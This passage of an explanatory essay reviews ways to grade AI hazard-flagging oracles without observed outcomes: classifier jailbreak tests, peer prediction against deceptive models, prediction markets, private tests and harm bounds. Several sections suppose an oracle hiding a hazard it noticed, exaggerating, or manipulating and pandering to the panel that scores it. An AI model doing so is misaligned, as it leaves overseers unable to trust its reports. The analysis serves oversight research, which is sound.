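Neither kind of test covers hazards that work in ways nobody yet understands. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 valued them for being neither toxic nor flammable. Scientists didn't connect them with damage to the ozone layer until 1974. A model that recognised every poison known in 1930 could still have cleared them. An oracle would be most useful for hazards like this, but testers can't plant a hazard they don't know about.

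### Grading a classifier against a written policy

AI developers already run systems that flag hazardous text, and mostly grade these systems against human or automated judgments. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such system. It starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden text, and classifiers trained on these examples screen users' requests and the model's replies.

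Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get forbidden information out of the model. Of these, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. To measure false alarms, Anthropic used a sample of 5,000 conversations from real users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

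Both figures depend on judgments under the policy. A reply about mustard gas counts as harmful because the constitution forbids it, and nobody tested what an attacker could do with it. The false-alarm figure counts the additional refusals as mistakes, on the reasonable assumption that nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless. If a few of the 19 users had been planning an attack, refusing them would have been correct, but the figure would still count those refusals as mistakes.

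As with Stripe's blocked payments, most of the flags could still be wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 is hazardous and the classifiers catch it, they would also flag about 38 harmless ones at this false-alarm rate, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. Finding the proportion of hazardous conversations would require the same missing outcomes.

Policy labels are still useful because they show whether a classifier does what its developer intended, and they cost far less than a laboratory trial. An operator who only wanted to enforce a rule such as "no working instructions for nerve agents" would need nothing more. But an operator who uses the same labels as evidence about H(released) has to assume that the policy correctly separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

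### Using experts' agreement as the missing outcome

Experts can also judge individual answers. A verdict that many experts share seems more trustworthy than one expert's opinion, but organisations often record only one expert's decision per case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate agreement among experts from such records, again using a child-maltreatment hotline as the example.

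Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict what the experts decided.
2. Find the cases where the model is confident, and check whether its prediction depends on the past decisions of many experts or only a few.
3. Where many experts support the prediction, use their decision as the label for training the final model. Elsewhere, use the recorded outcome.

The method significantly improved precision on a group of high-risk cases that the recorded outcome, placement outside the home, had missed. A child can be in danger without ending up in foster care. Similarly, if H is a death traceable to the answer, an expert might have good reason to flag an answer that would cause injuries but no deaths, and scoring the flag against H alone would count it as a false alarm.

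Experts may agree because they share a mistake. Suppose five experts each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging an answer. All five will be wrong about one time in 100,000. If a flawed textbook misleads all of them on 5% of answers, all five will be wrong at least one time in 20. The operator sees five matching verdicts in either case. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared false beliefs or biases may produce agreement, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. They offer a check for differences in how experts treat demographic groups, but describe its evidence as inconclusive.

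### Paying an oracle for predicting its peers

Another approach is to score one oracle's flag against another's. Rewarding them when their flags match is the obvious method, but it encourages each one to guess what the other will report. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If other people are unlikely to know the species, the labeller does better by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx". An oracle that noticed a subtle hazard would have the same reason not to flag it.

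*Peer prediction* methods try to avoid this by rewarding reports for the information they provide about other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. One model is the source, another is the target, and a third, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely the target's answer is with and without seeing the source's answer. The source receives

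log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

This is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict.

For example, suppose 20% of answers are dangerous. Two oracles examine each answer separately, and each judges it correctly 90% of the time. An honest oracle then flags 26% of answers. If one oracle flags an answer, the chance that the other does too rises from 26% to about 65%. With natural logarithms, the source's scores are:

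| Source reports | Target reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | ln(0.654/0.26) = 0.92 |
| Flag | Clear | ln(0.346/0.74) = −0.76 |
| Clear | Flag | ln(0.122/0.26) = −0.76 |
| Clear | Clear | ln(0.878/0.74) = 0.17 |

Agreeing to flag an answer scores higher than agreeing to clear it because flags are rarer. If an oracle judges an answer dangerous, its expected score is 0.34 for flagging it and −0.44 for clearing it. If it judges the answer safe, its expected score is 0.06 for clearing it and −0.56 for flagging it. An oracle therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting its real judgment, as long as the other oracle is honest. If both oracles flagged everything, each would score zero, because a report that never varies doesn't help predict anything.

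Qiu and colleagues restate a proof that if all the models start from the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher payoff. Because real models have different training data, Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups of models whose beliefs differ within limits.

Their experiments used questions from 85 subject areas and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, malicious training had made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful. Training it on peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model calculating the scores had only 135 million parameters. Language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction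 still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

These results suggest that a weak model could help keep a strong oracle honest, which matters here because the operator's checkers may well be weaker than the oracle. But the researchers could confirm the gains in truthfulness only because they knew the correct answers. The experiments don't show whether the method improves judgments that nobody can check.

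The evidence from people is less encouraging. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs without checking them and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work, partly because participants struggle to understand the payment rules. Simpler methods have done better. In one study of 1,284 people, those told to predict the forecasts of a skilled group were significantly more accurate than those who received no reward for accuracy. Training might avoid the problem of understanding the rules, since a model can learn from rewards without being told the formula.

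Peer scoring also has an advantage for the worst hazards, because it can give rewards immediately. Lehmann points out that experts have little reason to care about a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe. Similarly, an oracle trained on outcomes would get no training signal from a disaster that destroyed the training system.

### Letting a later report stand in for the outcome

If the target knows more than the source, its report is a better stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this idea to run a prediction market on a question that nobody can settle. For a hazard flag, it would work as follows:

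1. A flagger reports a probability of harm.
2. Another flagger sees the report, adds what it knows and gives a new probability. Others follow.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
4. The final report stands in for the outcome, and earlier flaggers are paid for moving the forecast toward it.
5. The last *k* flaggers receive a flat fee instead.

If the forecast was *p*₀ before a flagger reported *p*, and the final report is *r*, the flagger receives

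*r* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)).

Suppose a flagger raises the reported risk from 0.2 to 0.6. If the final report is 0.7, the flagger receives 0.56. It loses 0.51 if later flaggers find that the danger was imaginary and the final report is 0.1.

The flat fees address the temptation to exaggerate. Later flaggers see earlier reports, so a flagger could exaggerate to try to pull the final report in the same direction. Its influence shrinks as others contribute independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between a flagger's own estimate and what it expects the final report to be. If each flagger's private evidence points the right way 90% of the time, the limit is 2.22 × 0.6^*k*, so 11 later reports keep the gap below 0.01. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, 149 later reports are needed. In the 90% case, an operator who wanted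 an average of 20 scored reports per answer would need about 31 reports in all.

The operator could also have next year's oracle give the final report on this year's flags. This would be useful if the newer oracle had learned more biology. But if nobody had released any flagged answers, it would have no new outcomes to learn from either.

### When two oracles share a mistake

All these agreement methods depend on oracles making different mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that flaggers' private evidence is independent given the true outcome, so when an answer is harmless, one flagger's false alarm does not make another's more likely. Two oracles trained on much the same text may well break this assumption.

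Suppose both oracles rely on a public list of dangerous genetic sequences, but the list is unrelated to real danger. They flag the same 26% of answers. In the peer-prediction example, each scores ln(1/0.26) = 1.35 for every flag and ln(1/0.74) = 0.30 for every answer it clears, or 0.57 on average. That is more than four times the 0.13 averaged by the two oracles that judged correctly 90% of the time, because the mistaken pair always agrees.

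This doesn't contradict the proof, because the oracles are reporting honestly. Peer prediction rewards an oracle for reporting what it believes, and here both oracles believe the same false list. Adding more oracles doesn't help if they all use that list.

The market has the same problem. Suppose the initial risk is 0.2, and a dozen copies of one model all read a mistaken paper that calls an ingredient harmless. Each copy treats its reading as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. The forecast falls to 2.7% after one report, 0.3% after two and 0.03% after three. When the market closes near zero, the first copy receives about 0.2 for moving the forecast toward that value. If the operator had released the answer and harm had followed, the first copy would have lost 2.0 for the same report.

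Disagreement between oracles is more informative than agreement. If two oracles give opposite yes-or-no flags on 30 answers, exactly one flag on each answer is wrong, so at least one oracle has made 15 or more mistakes. This is true even if nobody knows which oracle it was or ever sees an outcome. An operator can therefore use disagreement to discover that its oracles' flags are unreliable, but even complete agreement wouldn't show that the flags are reliable.

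### Forecasting a private test

The operator could have the flagger forecast the result of a test that the operator will run privately, instead of consulting another oracle. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose this as a way to score every forecast without ever deliberately taking a bad action. The decision-maker keeps its own signal hidden and pays advisers for predicting it.

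For hazard flags, the signal could come from a laboratory screen or a sealed expert review. Suppose the screen is positive for two thirds of harmful answers and one third of harmless ones. If the flagger's real estimate of the risk is *q*, the chance of a positive result is

*s* = 1/3 + *q*/3.

A flagger that estimates the risk at 0.7 should forecast 0.567. The operator can recover the estimated risk *q* from the forecast *s* using *q* = 3*s* − 1, and can reward the flagger by the quadratic rule once the result is known, whether or not the answer is released. The flagger has no reason to influence the release decision, because that decision no longer affects its reward.

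Converting *s* back into a risk is difficult because the operator has to know how often the screen is positive for harmful answers of the flagged kind. Suppose the flagger forecasts 0.4. If the screen catches two thirds of such answers, as it does for familiar hazards, the risk is 0.2. If the hazard is new and the screen catches only 40%, the same forecast implies a risk of 1.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation where several learning agents each held a weak signal about one of two actions. The agents eventually performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. But the simulated decision-maker learned how to turn forecasts into decisions by observing the outcomes of the actions it chose. An operator that withholds every flagged answer would have no such outcomes to learn from.

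They also describe two versions for a decision-maker with no signal of its own. In the first, the decision-maker pays one adviser a share of the result and uses that adviser's signal as the test. In the second, it gets signals from two advisers by peer prediction, which would bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

### Keeping the flag out of the verdict that pays for it

If the oracle can influence whatever substitute the operator chooses, it can in effect grade itself. This is a worry even with a human panel, and a model acting as judge might also favour text that resembles its own. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a rule called *settlement factorization*, under which an adviser's report may influence the decision but must not influence the label that determines the adviser's payment. Here, the operator would use the flag to decide whether to release the answer,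 but the panel that later scores the flag would never see it or anything else the flagger wrote about the answer.

In practice, some influence usually reaches the panel. Let ε be the most this influence changes the probability of any verdict, compared with a fully shielded panel. If payments range from 0 to *L*, Della Penna proves that this influence reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2*L*ε. Half of this bound comes from the oracle manipulating the verdict, and half from the oracle pandering to a bias the panel already has.

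Suppose payments range from 0 to 1, and an honest flag earns at least 0.08 more on average than any lie when the panel is fully shielded. If ε is 0.05, leakage could reduce that advantage by up to 0.10, so the operator can't be sure that honesty still earns more. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't help, because it increases the rewards for honesty and manipulation by the same factor. Larger payments can outweigh only an interest that the oracle has in the decision itself, such as wanting people to read its answer.

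The operator could instead send a random share of answers to a fully shielded panel. In this example, sending more than 20% would again make honesty the oracle's better strategy. The oracle must not be able to affect which answers are chosen.

Scoring a flagger against the verdict of a group that includes it can also weaken its incentive to be honest. In one of Della Penna's examples, 11 advisers observe the same fact and each is right 90% of the time, so one report hardly ever changes the group's verdict. If everyone is paid according to that verdict and the true outcome, with payments that vary by at most 1, each adviser gains at most 0.0015 by being honest. If each is instead paid for matching the majority of the other ten, the gain is about 0.80.

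This protects the scoring from the oracle, but the scoring can still be wrong. Della Penna lists errors shared by all the advisers as a typical risk of using peers' reports as labels, and warns that separate calls to the same model can share biases. Even a panel perfectly shielded from the oracle will reward flags that match the faulty list of genetic sequences if it treats that list as correct.

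### Calculating an upper limit on the harm

The last substitute requires no verdict. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a system can calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm from the data it already has. They compare this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows who is right, it is safest to act on the most pessimistic member's forecast. That would usually be far too cautious, so the system ignores members whose theories the data have made implausible.

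To set an upper limit on the probability of harm, the system starts with a probability for each theory and updates these by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The upper limit is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

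Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds this limit for any action. The result doesn't require independent observations or an unchanging world.

For withheld answers, however, the limit can stay very high. Suppose there are two theories about what the oracle flags:

| | Starting probability | Chance that releasing a flagged answer causes harm |
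|---|---|---|
| **Theory A** | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| **Theory B** | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The theories make identical predictions about the answers the oracle clears. For 95% confidence even if theory B is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so this example uses 0.004. Theory B starts well above α, and the system keeps it. The upper limit on the risk is therefore 0.90.

As explained earlier, released answers can't distinguish between the two theories. After a million released answers, the theories' probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is still 0.90. If theory A is true, the limit holds but is 90 times higher than necessary.

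Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent observations, the true theory eventually overtakes all the others. That theorem doesn't help here because it requires every theory to make different predictions about the observations.

If the operator released two flagged answers and both proved harmless, the probability of theory B would fall to about 0.001. The system would then drop theory B, and the limit would fall to 0.01. But if theory B were true, each release would have a 90% chance of causing harm.

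Other evidence can sometimes distinguish between the theories without a release. If theory B also implied that a protein in the flagged recipes binds to human cells, a laboratory could test for binding. If it found none, theory B would become less probable and the limit could fall. Reasoned bounds are most useful in cases like this, because they can combine laboratory results, historical cases and expert knowledge in one calculation. How much they help depends on whether the theories that predict harm also predict something the operator can safely observe.

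The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero, and the operator has to choose α without knowing that probability. The calculation also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of where to get it to future work. As long as the recording of harm works properly, the data can't separate the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "someone recorded harm". The exact calculation would also be far too large for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and an oracle might find and exploit the network's errors.

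In a small experiment, the results depended heavily on α. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the system blocked nearly every option, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the system blocked few options, its risk estimates for the dangerous ones were usually too low, and the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, the system did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the theories' forecasts.

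Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, but nobody can show that a flagged answer is harmless without letting people read it.
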